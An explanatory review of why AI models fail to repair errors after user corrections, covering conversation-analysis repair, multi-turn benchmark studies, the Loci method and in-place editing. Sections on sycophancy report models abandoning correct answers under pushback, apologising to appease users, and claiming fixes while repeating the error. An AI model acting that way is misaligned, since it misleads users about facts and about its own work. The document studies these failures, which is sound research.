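# How AI Models Misread Corrective Feedback as a New Constraint to Satisfy

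## What a correction asks for and how a model can misread it

A user gives an AI model corrective feedback by telling it that something in its earlier output is wrong or unwanted. For example, a user tells the assistant in a banking app "Transfer 50 euros to Robert", then "No, 40". The user wants the assistant to change the amount of the pending payment. An assistant that takes the second message as a new instruction prepares a second payment, and Robert ends up with 90 euros. *A Multimodal GUI Architecture for Interfacing with LLM-Based Conversational Assistants* (van Dam, 2025) uses this exchange to argue that a speech assistant must reliably tell repairs from continuations. In van Dam's design, the language model operates the app through a software call with a yes/no field for "new transfer". The field stays at "no" unless the user clearly starts another payment, as in "Also transfer 50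 to Mary". The app treats any other change of amount or recipient as an edit to the payment already on the screen.

A general chat model that writes essays, draws charts or edits code usually has no such field, so it has to work out the purpose of the user's message from the words alone. A user who sends a *correction*, or complaint, normally wants a *repair*, which means finding the source of the error and removing the error from the output while leaving the rest intact. The model may instead treat the message as a *constraint*, a condition that the output must meet, like "departs after 18:00" or "contains no lamp". Its next output can then satisfy the wording of the complaint without fixing the error.

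### Repair between people

Conversation analysts, who study recordings of ordinary talk, have examined repair since the 1970s. *The Preference for Self-Correction in the Organization of Repair in Conversation* (Schegloff, Jefferson and Sacks, 1977) divides it into parts that are just as easy to find in a chat log. The *trouble source* is the talk that causes the difficulty, *initiation* is the signal that something needs attention, and *completion* is the fix, though some attempts fail. The paper uses "repair" rather than "correction" because people also rework talk that contains no audible mistake (one speaker broke off after "the bell" to say "the doorbell") and leave many real mistakes uncorrected.

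The person who starts a repair in conversation doesn't have to finish it. A listener who says "Huh?" or "Who?" locates the trouble, more or less precisely, and leaves the speaker to fix it. A speaker who says "Not terra cotta. Terrazzo." both locates the trouble and fixes it. Complaints to a model vary in the same way. A user who says "this looks off" indicates only that there is a problem. One who says "the axis is wrong" also locates it, and one who says "start the axis at zero" also specifies the fix, which the model then has to carry out.

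The form closest to a user's complaint is *third-position repair*, in which a speaker corrects a misunderstanding that the other person's reply has revealed. Schegloff (1992), in *Repair after Next Turn*, gives an example in which a press officer at a civil defence headquarters asks the chief engineer which ones are closed and which are open. He starts pointing out shelters. She says, "I don't mean on the shelters, I mean on the roads", and he answers "Oh!" and starts again with the roads. Her request is in first position, his mistaken reply in second, and her repair in third.

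Schegloff found that such repairs draw on four components, nearly always in the same order, although speakers often leave some out:

- an opening signal, usually "no";
- an acceptance of the other person's reply, which speakers use almost only when that reply was an apology or an excuse;
- a rejection of the misunderstanding ("I don't mean X");
- the repair proper, usually introduced by "I mean", which contrasts, rewords, specifies or explains the original request.

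The repair reopens the first turn, so the engineer answers the *original question* again, and this step matters most for AI models. His new answer replaces the old one. He doesn't add roads to his list of shelters, or look for closed things that meet the extra condition of not being shelters. *Repairs in a Block World* (Chiyah-Garcia, Suglia and Eshghi, 2024) applies the same scheme to a person instructing a robot arm. The person makes a request, the robot responds wrongly, the person corrects it, and the robot responds to the original request again in light of the correction.

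Not every complaint fits this scheme. "No, to Robert", after the assistant misheard the name as "Robin", is third-position repair. "No, 40", after the user misspoke, is the user correcting their own words, which the assistant had understood. A model can also understand the request but make a mistake in carrying it out, in which case the trouble source is in the model's turn. Van Dam notes that the payment assistant has to do the same thing whether it misheard or the user misspoke. In a longer piece of work the difference matters, because the model needs to revisit its interpretation if it misread the request and its draft if it made a slip. The user sees only the result and often cannot tell which happened.

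Third-position repair also works only if the reply exposes the misunderstanding. *Trace Mutation in Human-LLM Dialogue* (Bensen, 2026) describes a coding session in which a user postponed unifying a framework. The model agreed warmly, then listed the unification among the things to abandon. When Bensen showed the exchange to models from ten families, none spotted the reversal without help. This is a single case that one person annotated, but it shows how a misreading can go unnoticed at the point where a user would normally object.

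### How a correction reaches a chat model

A chat model receives a correction as more text. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a documentation page for a widely used language-model library, explains that chat models, like other language models, continue a sequence of tokens (small units of text). Before each reply, the software joins the whole conversation into one such sequence. According to the same page, it often inserts control tokens to mark which turns belong to the user and which to the model.

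A correction comes after the request and the model's faulty output, and both normally stay in the sequence. The markers identify the speaker but do not distinguish a correction from a new request, and nothing indicates that the old draft has been replaced. The model has to infer which parts of the earlier text still hold. Its accumulated interpretation of what the user wants, its *working state*, can still contain an error that the user has already pointed out.

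How a model responds to correction depends heavily on what developers do after the first and largest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text. Three methods are most common in this later training.

*Supervised fine-tuning* trains a model on example conversations to make the example replies more probable. According to *Controllable AI* (2026), it brings out and formats existing abilities more than it adds new ones. When the examples include corrections, the model learns to imitate however the demonstrators responded. If their revised drafts open with an apology and a summary of the changes, the model learns to open that way too.

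*Preference optimisation* trains a model on comparisons between responses. In the version with human feedback described in *Large Language Models* (2026), people rank answers, a separate reward model learns to predict their preferences, and training then steers the chat model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation omits the reward model. *WildTrace* (2026) writes its training data as triplets, $(q, y^+, y^-)$, of a prompt, a preferred response and a less preferred one, and training raises the likelihood of the preferred response relative to the other. Both versions reward the responses that raters prefer. A rater comparing two replies to a complaint may judge them by whether the error is gone or by how polite they are.

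*Reinforcement learning* scores outputs that the model itself produces. *Controllable AI* gives the objective as $\max_\theta \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_\theta}[R(x)]$, which means choosing the model's parameters, $\theta$, so that its outputs, $x$, earn the highest average reward, $R$. The reward can encode human preferences, in which case the method overlaps with preference optimisation, or it can come from an automatic check. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, distinguishes a learned judge from a program, such as a unit test or an exact-match check. *WildTrace* outlines one common algorithm, which samples a group of answers to the same question and credits each according to how its reward compares with the others'. A program rewards only what it tests, so if it tests only for the fault that the user named, an output that fixes this fault but damages something else earns the same reward as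 one that fixes it without other damage.

### Five responses to one complaint

Suppose a user asks for a bar chart of two shops' sales, 60 units and 90 units, and the model starts the vertical axis at 50. The bars are then 10 and 40 units tall, so the busier shop seems to sell four times as much as the other, when it actually sells 1.5 times as much. The user wants the axis to start at zero and writes, "The axis shouldn't start at 50. It exaggerates the difference."

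In a **repair**, the model finds the setting that put the lower limit at 50, perhaps an automatic one that fits the axis to the data, and changes it so that the axis starts at zero. The colours, labels and order of the shops stay the same, and the bars' lengths are now in the ratio 3 to 2.

**Literal compliance** satisfies the wording of the complaint but not its purpose. The model might move the start of the axis from 50 to 40, which still makes the busier shop look two and a half times as large. Or it might delete the numbers along the axis, which leaves the distortion in place and makes it harder to notice.

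**Appeasement** means changing something, or apologising, because the user is displeased, without checking whether there is an error. For example, a user complains that a chart is misleading because its axis doesn't start at zero. The model apologises, agrees and redraws the chart in a different style. It would have done much the same if the axis had started at zero and the user had misread it.

In **justification**, the model explains its choice when the user wanted it fixed. For example, it replies that starting the axis at 50 makes small differences easier to see. In a subtler form, the model corrects the chart but adds a caption saying that the axis starts at zero to avoid exaggerating the difference. The user knows why the caption is there, but a colleague who receives the chart next week won't, and may think someone was accused of exaggerating.

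The last response is **repeating the error**. The model returns the chart with its axis still at 50, sometimes with a message saying it has fixed the problem.

Actual replies mix these responses. An apology followed by an exact repair is harmless, so the tone of a reply is a poor guide to which response the user got, and the user has to look at the chart. But the chart doesn't show the cause. An axis that starts at 40 may come from a model that misunderstood the complaint, changed a number to placate the user, or tried to start the axis at zero and failed.

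### Why a complaint is ambiguous

Reading a correction as a new constraint is understandable, because many follow-up messages do add a requirement. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) puts messages that rephrase, correct or constrain an earlier prompt into a single category. One student wrote "no i mean without using boolean". The wording doesn't show whether the student had meant this from the start or thought of it after seeing the first answer. Another asked ChatGPT to "keep the whole essay, just reduce the entire word count", which looks like both a complaint that the model had cut too much and a condition for the next draft.

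People meet the same difficulty. In one of Schegloff's recordings, a visiting researcher asks the keeper of office supplies whether she has a calendar. She reaches for the one on her desk. He asks whether she has one that hangs on the wall, and she says, "Oh, you want one." Schegloff classed the second question as a follow-up request because the researcher did not present it as a correction, though some readers of his analysis took it for a repair. The extra condition made the woman reconsider the first question instead of just narrowing her search. She had thought he wanted to look something up, and now realised that he wanted a calendar to keep. A good listener can use even a genuine constraint as evidence of an earlier misunderstanding.

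Users can also correct a system without explicitly saying it is wrong. Callers to DIALOGOS, an early Italian railway information line, very often began a repair by repeating their previous words more loudly, without saying "no", according to *On the use of expectations for detecting and repairing human-machine miscommunication*. The system had to recognise the error from the repetition and from the caller's failure to answer its yes/no question. A chat user who pastes the same request again may also be correcting the model.

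*Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (Abbaschian, 2026) describes the general problem using speech-act theory, which distinguishes the words someone says from the act they perform by saying them. A listener can hear every word correctly and still mistake the act, for instance by taking a warning for a promise. Schegloff's recordings include a form of this problem that is relevant to appeasement and justification. People who think they have heard a complaint respond with an apology or an excuse. In one exchange, a woman tells her on-and-off boyfriend that the uncertainty over her party is bugging her, and he says he is sorry. She tells him it's okay and explains that the party was a late idea. An apology is a fitting answer to a friend's complaint, but someone waiting for a corrected chart still needs the chart.

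Some complaints are also mistaken, and then the right response is to leave the output alone and say why. Lachenmaier, Bultmann and Zarrieß (2026), in *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?*, tested this with maths problems and five models released in 2025 or earlier. After each answer they asked "Are you sure?", asked the same thing while naming the answer, or suggested a different answer ("Shouldn't it be 36?"), which was never right for the solvable problems. These follow-ups challenge an answer without adding a requirement, so the experiment measures only reactions to complaints. GPT-4o kept more than 99% of its correct answers to the solvable problems, whichever follow-up it received, while a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 kept between 57% and 69%. But when the first answer was wrong, GPT-4o kept it in 72% to 73% of cases, while the DeepSeek model corrected 62% to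 70%. The figures for wrong answers are less reliable because there were few of them (3% of about 2,500 problems for GPT-4o, 5% for DeepSeek). Still, GPT-4o mostly kept its answers and the DeepSeek model often changed them, whether they were right or wrong, and neither habit amounts to checking whether the complaint is justified.

There are three main explanations for why a model doesn't fix an error after a justified complaint. The first is that it misreads the report of an error as another condition to satisfy. The second is that it responds to the user's displeasure instead of the error, which would make the failure related to *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with or please the user at the expense of accuracy. The third is that it understands what the user wants but cannot make the change.

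## The view that the model misreads what the correction means

A model that misreads a correction can work competently and still leave the error in place because it is doing the wrong task. The banking assistant, for instance, correctly prepares the unwanted second payment.

If this view is right, a model that fails over several messages should succeed when it gets the whole request in one clear message, because it had the ability all along. Correcting the model's interpretation should also help more than complaining again about its output. Researchers have tested both predictions, but mostly with follow-up messages that add or change a detail rather than complain about a faulty answer.

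### Requests that arrive in pieces

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, split requests with known answers into pieces. One is a school maths problem about Jay, who wants 60 snowballs and makes 20 an hour, while 2 melt every 15 minutes. The user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight. The other facts follow one message at a time, and a second language model plays the user and chooses which to reveal next. If the melting comes last, a model that has already answered will probably have said three hours. But Jay loses 8 snowballs an hour to melting, so he gains only 12 and needs five hours. A model that understands the last message has to discard its answer and redo the calculation, even though the message doesn't say that three hours is wrong.

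The conference version, by Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), covers 15 models released in 2025 or earlier and more than 200,000 simulated conversations. The six kinds of task range from writing Python functions to summarising documents. On average, the models scored 39% lower when the request was split across several messages. GPT-4o, for example, fell from 94% to 68% on the maths problems. When the researchers put the same pieces into a single message as a bulleted list, the models kept 95% of their original score, so the rewording itself lowered scores only slightly.

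Laban and colleagues ran each request ten times per model. They defined a model's *aptitude* as the 90th percentile of its scores, and its *unreliability* as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Splitting the request lowered aptitude by 16% but more than doubled unreliability. A model that failed in one run often solved the same task in another, which fits a misreading better than a lack of skill.

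Early answers did particularly badly. In the code and maths tasks, conversations averaged 31 out of 100 when the model first attempted a full answer in the first fifth, and 64 when it waited until the last fifth. The researchers did not control the timing, so other differences between the conversations may explain part of the gap. Still, a model that answers early has to guess the missing details, and its guesses stay in the conversation alongside what the user says.

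In four of the tasks, the final attempts were also 20% to 300% longer than answers to the complete request, and even the fully correct programs were 27% longer. Laban and colleagues conclude that the models rely too much on their earlier attempts and fail to discard the assumptions in them. A model that treats each message as one more condition would produce this pattern, because it would keep adding to its draft instead of going back to the question.

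The loss disappeared in a seventh task, translation, which the researchers tried with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. Each message added two more German sentences to translate, and the model could leave its earlier translation unchanged. Multiple messages therefore don't cause the problem by themselves. The models had trouble in tasks where a new message could force them to rework what they had already written.

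When Laban and colleagues inspected 200 of the conversations, they found that the simulated user mostly sent follow-ups and seldom corrected the model outright. In one variant, however, after giving the last piece of the request, the user tells the model that its earlier solutions were wrong, lists every requirement again and asks for another attempt. This raised GPT-4o's score from 59% to 77%, compared with 93% when it got the whole request at the start. GPT-4o-mini's score rose from 50% to 67%, compared with 87%. About half of the loss therefore remained even though the model now had the full request in one message. The main difference from a fresh start was that its old answers were still in the conversation.

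### Fragments that look like approval

*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same benchmark to argue that interpretation is the main problem. The paper argues that training rewards helpful answers over repeated questions, so a model given an incomplete request fills in what a typical user would want. The user's next message is often a fragment that doesn't mention the guess. The user may mean it as a correction, but the model often takes it as confirmation and builds on the guess.

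The paper expresses the argument as a formula:

$$P(R \mid C) = \sum_{I} P(R \mid I)\,P(I \mid C)$$

Here $C$ is the conversation so far, $I$ a possible intent and $R$ the response. $P(R \mid I)$ describes how the model carries out a known intent, and $P(I \mid C)$ how it infers the intent from the conversation. Liu and colleagues argue that as a conversation goes on, the model carries out a known intent about as well as before but gets worse at inferring the intent. The formula holds only if the rest of the conversation doesn't affect the response once the model knows the intent. This strong assumption excludes the possibility that an earlier wrong answer makes the response worse even when the model knows what the user wants.

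Their remedy is a *mediator*, a language model that reads the conversation and rewrites it as one complete request, which the assistant then answers. Another component, the *refiner*, writes the mediator's guidelines by comparing failed conversations with successful single-message versions of the same tasks, using five examples per task. Under one example guideline, the mediator assumes that users are dissatisfied with a solution unless they have explicitly approved it. The table shows average scores on code, database, tool-use and maths tasks.

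| Model | Whole request at once | Request in pieces | In pieces, with mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.9 | 53.6 | 73.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.7 | 48.5 | 72.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 94.7 | 60.8 | 81.9 |

The mediator recovered more than half of the loss for each model. Forgetting doesn't seem to be the main cause, because a memory system that retrieves facts from earlier messages raised GPT-4o-mini's score only from 53.6 to 56.5, and summaries of the conversation raised it only to 54.7.

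These results support the view less directly than Liu and colleagues suggest. They argue that larger models cannot close the gap because the conversation lacks information that users left out. In this benchmark, however, the user has supplied every piece by the end, and the mediator rebuilds the request from that same conversation. The mediator also both clarifies the request and hides the assistant's earlier answers, because the assistant sees only the rewritten version. Either change could have produced the gain. One set of guidelines that the refiner produced includes an instruction for the mediator to take facts only from the user and ignore the AI's responses.

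### How one misread constraint blocks recovery

In a long conversation, many earlier interpretations could be wrong, and a complaint rarely identifies which one is. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (Morosini, Sun and Perakis, 2026) describes this problem mathematically and proposes a method called Loci for finding the misreading.

They start with a finite set of *candidate intents*, $\mathcal{X}$, such as all the flights on sale. One of these, $X$, is the flight the user wants. Each exchange carries an *intended constraint*, $\ell_i$, which equals 1 for candidates that fit what the user meant and 0 for the others. The assistant cannot observe this constraint directly, so it stores its own reading, the *applied constraint* $\tilde{\ell}_i$. These readings make up its working state. If a reading gives the right flight a 0, the assistant stops considering that flight, and later constraints can only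 narrow the set further.

In the paper's example, the assistant asks what departure time works and the user replies, "Not before 6 p.m." The assistant mistakenly records that the flight must leave before 6 p.m. Suppose there are twelve flights, six before that time and six after. The assistant offers one of the earlier flights, and the user says no.

An assistant that treats this "no" as one more constraint rules out that flight and offers another early one, until it has gone through all six early flights and has nothing left to offer. If it instead treats the "no" as evidence that it misread the request, it can go back to the departure time. Reversing that one constraint makes the right flight available again. The engineer in Schegloff's recording did much the same when he dropped the shelters and answered the original question about roads.

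To decide which reading to reconsider, Loci estimates how plausible each candidate is after the rejection. A candidate that fits reading $i$ gets the weight $\rho_i$, the assumed reliability of that reading. A candidate that conflicts with it gets $(1-\rho_i)\,q_i(x)$, where $q_i(x)$ reflects how likely the assistant would be to make this particular mistake if $x$ were the right answer. Loci multiplies each candidate's weights together, along with its prior probability. It then sets the rejected candidate to zero and scales the rest to sum to one. The result is a belief, $b(x)$, and the score for each reading is the total belief in the candidates that the reading excludes:

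$$c_i = \sum_{x \in \mathcal{X}} b(x)\,\bigl[1 - \tilde{\ell}_i(x)\bigr]$$

In the flight example, assume that all twelve flights are equally likely at first, that a reading is right nine times in ten, and that every $q_i(x)$ is 1. After the first rejection, each of the five remaining early flights has a weight of 0.9, and each of the six late ones has a weight of 0.1. The probability that the assistant misread the departure time is therefore $0.6/5.1$, or about 12%. If the assistant keeps offering early flights, this probability rises to 40% after five rejections and 100% after six.

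Loci then takes the reading with the highest score and chooses between three actions:

- **keep**: if the score is below a lower threshold, leave the working state alone and carry on;
- **verify**: if it is between the two thresholds, ask the user whether the reading is right, and remove it if it isn't;
- **mask**: if it reaches the upper threshold, remove the reading without asking.

With thresholds of, say, 10% and 50%, the assistant would check the departure time after the first rejection. It would ask one question instead of making five more failed offers.

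A simpler rule applies when exactly one reading is wrong. Suppose the user also asked for a fare under 200 euros, and the assistant recorded this correctly. All six late flights meet the limit, but two of the early ones cost more, so the assistant considers only the four cheap early flights. It offers one, and the user says no. If the assistant misread the time, the right flight is one of the six late ones, which only the time constraint excludes. If it misread the price, the right flight is one of the two expensive early ones, which only the price constraint excludes. Morosini and colleagues prove that the probability that reading $i$ is at fault is $N_i/N$, where $N_i$ is the number of candidates that reading $i$ alone excludes and $N$ is the sum of these numbers over all readings. In the example, the probability that the assistant misread the time is 6/8, or 75%. The rule assumes that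 all the candidates are equally likely beforehand, and that the readings are equally reliable and equally prone to each mistake.

### Tests of Loci

Morosini and colleagues first tested Loci on a version of Twenty Questions, in which the assistant narrows a list of animals, foods, objects or places by asking yes/no questions. They planted misreadings at known points and checked whether a method ranked a real misreading first after the assistant had failed. When each answer had a 50% chance of a planted error, Loci ranked a real misreading first in 74.4% of failed games. Counting candidates by the single-error rule succeeded in 62.8%, and picking at random succeeded in 55% because so many readings were wrong. At an error rate of 10%, Loci and the counting rule were almost level, at 51% and 50%. Loci's advantage therefore comes mainly from games with several misreadings, which the counting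 rule doesn't allow for.

In a second experiment, Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, played both the assistant and the user and made its own mistakes. After a wrong guess, Loci needed 46% to 79% fewer additional turns than the best competing method to reach the right answer, depending on the category. Loci took about 8 turns on average, while restarting the game took about 42, because a restart also discards everything the assistant had understood correctly. Recovery took longer when the researchers had Llama rank its own likely errors than when they used Loci's ranking, even though both approaches then checked the suspected readings with the user. The researchers suggest that the original misreadings may also distort the model's diagnosis.

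The complaints in these games only reject a guess, so the experiments measure responses to complaints, not to new requirements. They show that one stored misreading can make an assistant fail repeatedly, and that finding it speeds up recovery. They don't show how often chat models fail for this reason. In the first experiment, the researchers inserted the misreadings themselves. In the second, some "misreadings" may be factual mistakes, because the assistant itself determines how its question would be answered for each candidate. An assistant that wrongly classifies penguins as able to fly will exclude the penguin when told the target can't fly, even if it interpreted the user's reply correctly.

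Loci also needs a complete list of candidates and a user whose goal stays fixed. That suits a flight booking better than an essay, for which nobody can list every possible draft. If the user changes their mind, Loci may mistake the change for a correction of an earlier misreading.

### Editing the answer instead of complaining about it

Users can avoid having to explain a correction by making it themselves. *In-Place Feedback* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2025) lets the user edit the faulty passage in the model's answer and delete whatever depends on it. The model then continues writing from there. If a maths solution goes wrong in its third line, the user fixes that line and deletes the rest, so the model's context contains neither the old mistake nor a message about it.

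Choi and colleagues designed the method to prevent three failures that they observed when users sent corrections as messages:

- the model spoils parts of its answer that were right;
- it ignores the correction and repeats the mistake;
- it makes the correction but introduces new errors in the reasoning that follows.

They compared the methods on five sets of maths, science, coding and logic problems, using five open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. In most of these tests, GPT-5-mini stood in for the expert. It pointed out the earliest serious error and suggested a fix without giving away the final answer. For in-place feedback, it also edited the model's text. In-place feedback gave the highest accuracy on all five sets.

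In a further comparison that helps to show why, the model received the edited answer in a new message, with the old conversation still in place. The table shows the percentage of problems the model had solved by the last round of feedback.

| Problems and model | Before feedback | Correction as a message | Edited answer as a message | In-place feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard maths, Qwen2.5 7B | 55.0 | 86.2 | 85.8 | 92.8 |
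| Hard maths, Gemma 3 4B | 49.2 | 82.8 | 84.6 | 87.6 |
| Graduate science, Qwen2.5 7B | 10.3 | 46.0 | 61.1 | 69.1 |
| Graduate science, Gemma 3 4B | 5.6 | 27.0 | 51.6 | 53.2 |

On the science questions, most of the gain came from writing the correction into the answer, even though the old conversation remained. This fits the misreading view, because the model no longer had to work out which passage the criticism referred to or what to do about it. On the maths problems, most of the gain came only when the model continued directly from the edited text, without the old conversation, which misreading alone doesn't predict.

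The edits also make part of the correction for the model. To see how much this matters, Choi and colleagues tried feedback that identified an error without saying how to fix it. Both methods did much worse, though in-place feedback was still better. On the science questions, Qwen solved 23% with in-place feedback and 16% with ordinary messages. Much of the benefit in the main experiment therefore came from the suggested fix.

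Fifteen people who had written academic papers also tried the methods on summaries of papers they knew. They rated in-place editing above ordinary messages on all five questions, with the largest difference in fatigue. They gave the highest ratings to having a free choice between the two. Several said they restructured a summary through messages, then polished the details by hand. Some found editing less useful when they didn't know how to fix a passage themselves, which is when a user most needs the model to understand a complaint.

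### Whether the gains show a misunderstanding

The main objection to this view is that editing the conversation could improve results even if the model hadn't misunderstood it. The model might have known what the user wanted but kept copying from a wrong draft, in which case removing the draft would help. The mediator and in-place feedback both remove such drafts, so their success fits either explanation.

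Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Contextual Inertia*, favour the second account. They argue that models stick to their earlier reasoning even after the user has explicitly corrected it. In one of their set-ups, the user states a problem with some wrong figures, as when the bank customer says 50 and means 40, and then corrects them one at a time. This tests how models handle corrections to a request, not complaints about a faulty answer. In the other set-up, the user only adds information.

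Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o compare each final answer with the one before it. The two were usually very similar, to about the same degree whether the conversation ended well or badly. GPT-4o also traced 70% to 90% of the wrong final answers to earlier responses. The models could solve these problems more than 70% of the time from a single complete message, so they did not simply lack the skill. But the analysis doesn't separate misreading from copying. If the third line of a solution still uses an old figure, the model may have missed the correction, or registered it and repeated the line anyway.

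A more direct test is to ask the model what the user wants. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) did this with GPT-5.1 on school maths problems in which the user added a detail, changed one, or moved on to a related task. After each message, the model had to state the user's current intent, and a separate judge checked the statement. The next table shows these results and GPT-5.1's accuracy in solving the problems, both for conversations with two changes of the same kind. Without any changes, it solved 98% of the problems.

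| What the user did twice | Intent stated correctly | Problem solved correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Added a detail | 98% | 97% |
| Changed a detail | 96% | 96.5% |
| Moved to a related task | 82% | 87% |

GPT-5.1 nearly always identified what the user wanted when the user added or changed a detail, which counts against any general claim that models misread follow-ups. But it also solved nearly all of these problems, so there was little failure to explain. Its accuracy fell mainly when the user moved to another task, which is also when it misstated the user's intent more often. These averages fit the misreading view, but they don't show whether the model failed on the same problems where it misstated the intent.

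Tack and colleagues also tested a case where the model didn't have to infer the user's intent. GPT-5.5 wrote database queries while the user's request changed, and the researchers restated the full current request at every turn. When the user had moved between tasks, this raised accuracy from 65% to 75%, compared with 80% when the same requests were given in a single message. On these figures, about two thirds of the loss came from not keeping track of the request. The rest remained even when the request was restated, which contradicts the assumption in Liu and colleagues' formula that the earlier conversation is irrelevant once the intent is known.

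In all of these cases, the user changes the request without calling any answer wrong. The closest evidence on complaints comes from Choi and colleagues' logic puzzles, where the feedback includes statements such as "the name of House 1 is Eric, not Alice". Such feedback is hard to misinterpret, yet the models adopted less of it as the conversation grew longer. They also fixed fewer of the errors that the feedback hadn't mentioned. When the researchers removed the earlier rounds, two of the three models they analysed fixed more of those unmentioned errors. A model that had only misunderstood the latest message would have no obvious reason to improve when older messages were removed.

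A defender of the misreading view can reply that stating the user's intent when asked is different from using it. The old draft may still supply the interpretation that guides the next draft. For example, a model might answer that the user wants a flight after 6 p.m. but continue from a search limited to early flights. This reply fits the idea that a model's working state differs from the text of the conversation, and it would explain why removing old answers helps.

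But the reply also weakens the view, because if "misreading" includes every case in which a model states the correction accurately and then fails to apply it, no experiment could separate misreading from an inability to make the repair. The view remains testable only if a misreading also shows up outside the failed repair, such as in a wrong answer when someone asks the model what the user is complaining about. By that standard, misreading explains some failures, especially after a change of task, but not those in which a model restates a constraint correctly and still breaks it.

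## The view that the model responds to displeasure, not to the error

Misreading cannot explain why some models restate a complaint correctly and still leave the error in place. The second explanation is that the model reacts to the user's unhappiness. On this view, a complaint acts as social pressure, which the model relieves by apologising, agreeing or changing something, whether or not there is an error.

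If a model responds to displeasure and not to the error, it should give up correct answers as well as wrong ones when someone objects, because the pressure is the same in both cases. It should also make more changes for an upset user than for a calm one who gives the same information. Many experiments test the first prediction, but few test the second. Nearly all of them measure reactions to complaints, not to new requirements, but the complaints are scripted and usually concern questions with a single right answer. The experiments show when a model changes its answer, but provide little evidence about whether it can repair a chart or an essay.

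### Two kinds of sycophancy

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five assistants, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, and found two behaviours that are easy to mistake for one.

In one experiment, AI assistants commented on maths solutions, arguments and poems. Sometimes the user mentioned liking, disliking or having written the text. The assistants praised the same text more when the user liked it or had written it, and criticised it more when the user disliked it. They shifted their opinions towards the user's, but no user in this experiment complained about the assistants' own work.

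In another experiment, the user did complain, replying to the assistant's answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The assistants sometimes replaced a correct answer with a wrong one, even after stating high confidence in the correct one. In one example, GPT-4 correctly named China as the largest rice producer in 2020, then apologised and switched to India. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

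A model could show one of these behaviours without the other. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) give some reason to treat such behaviours as separate in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*. They compared a model's internal activations when it praised the user, agreed with a false claim and agreed with a true one. Each behaviour had its own pattern, and strengthening one pattern mainly changed that behaviour. The models could also answer the questions correctly when no user made a claim, so agreeing with a false claim was not due to ignorance. However, in the main experiments the user made the claim at the outset, and the model did not have to defend an earlier answer.

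Sharma and colleagues traced sycophancy partly to preference optimisation. They had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of replies on 23 features, then estimated how each feature affected which reply people preferred. Matching the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors, but no single feature changed the probability that a reply was preferred by more than about 6%, and people also favoured truthful replies. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) repeats the exercise on three datasets and finds that preferred replies were somewhat more validating on average. However, ties were common, and the largest differences often came where agreeing with the user was appropriate. Raters may therefore reward agreement in some settings, but these results don't show that they reward a model for giving in to a mistaken complaint.

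### Counting the answers lost and gained

A count of dropped correct answers gives only half of the effect of a complaint, because the same complaint can also prompt a model to fix a wrong answer. Two rates are needed:

- the **abandonment rate**, $a$, is the share of initially correct answers that become wrong after a complaint;
- the **rescue rate**, $r$, is the share of initially wrong answers that become correct.

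Suppose a model answers a share $p$ of the questions correctly at first. After a complaint about every answer, it loses $p \times a$ of its answers and gains $(1-p) \times r$. The change in accuracy is therefore:

$$\Delta = (1-p)\,r - p\,a$$

*Room to Reconsider* (Lee, 2026) derives a break-even rule from this formula. Complaining about every answer raises accuracy only if $p$ is below $r/(r+a)$. A model that is nearly always right has far more correct answers to abandon than wrong ones to fix, so even a low abandonment rate can outweigh a high rescue rate.

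### A chemistry model that is told it is wrong

Aneesh, Ibarraran and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning*, measured both rates in Resonance-8B, a small model that predicts the main product of a chemical reaction. They built it from Qwen3-8B, a general-purpose open model, in three stages:

1. They fine-tuned it on 40,000 explanations of reactions by a larger model, Kimi K3.
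2. They had it answer each training question eight times and fine-tuned it on answers that a program had confirmed as correct.
3. They applied preference optimisation to pairs of its own answers, one right and one wrong, so that it learned to favour the right one.

After each stage, they asked the model about 5,000 new reactions and followed every answer with a message, whether or not the answer was right. A neutral message invited the model to review its work and keep or change the answer. A mildly doubtful one said there might be an issue, and a blunt one said the answer was incorrect. The last row of the table is a comparison in which the model answered the original question again without seeing its first answer.

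| Follow-up | Correct answers lost, stages 1 / 2 / 3 | Wrong answers fixed, stages 1 / 2 / 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral review | 5.7% / 3.2% / 3.6% | 1.3% / 1.1% / 1.8% |
| Mild doubt | 10.6% / 7.8% / 11.7% | 2.8% / 2.9% / 3.9% |
| Told it is wrong | 31.0% / 21.5% / 32.3% | 6.3% / 6.0% / 6.4% |
| Question asked afresh | 41.8% / 28.0% / 25.1% | 17.2% / 17.7% / 17.4% |

When told that it was wrong, the model abandoned 22% to 32% of its correct answers and corrected about 6% of its wrong ones. Suppose it answers 40 of 100 questions correctly and is then told that every answer is wrong. At the 32% rate, it would lose 12.8 correct answers and gain 3.6 from the 60 wrong ones, leaving about 31 correct. At these rates, complaining about every answer would raise the model's accuracy only if it were right less than 16% of the time to begin with.

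Aneesh and colleagues conclude that the model treats negative feedback as an instruction to change its answer instead of weighing it as evidence. But the blunt message did instruct the model to change its answer. It said, "Work out where the reasoning went wrong and give the correct product," so a model that obeyed could not keep its answer. The software had also removed the model's earlier reasoning from the conversation, leaving only the final answer to inspect. The mild message is a fairer test because it asked only for a double check. It roughly doubled or tripled the abandonment rate compared with a neutral review, a much smaller effect than the blunt message had.

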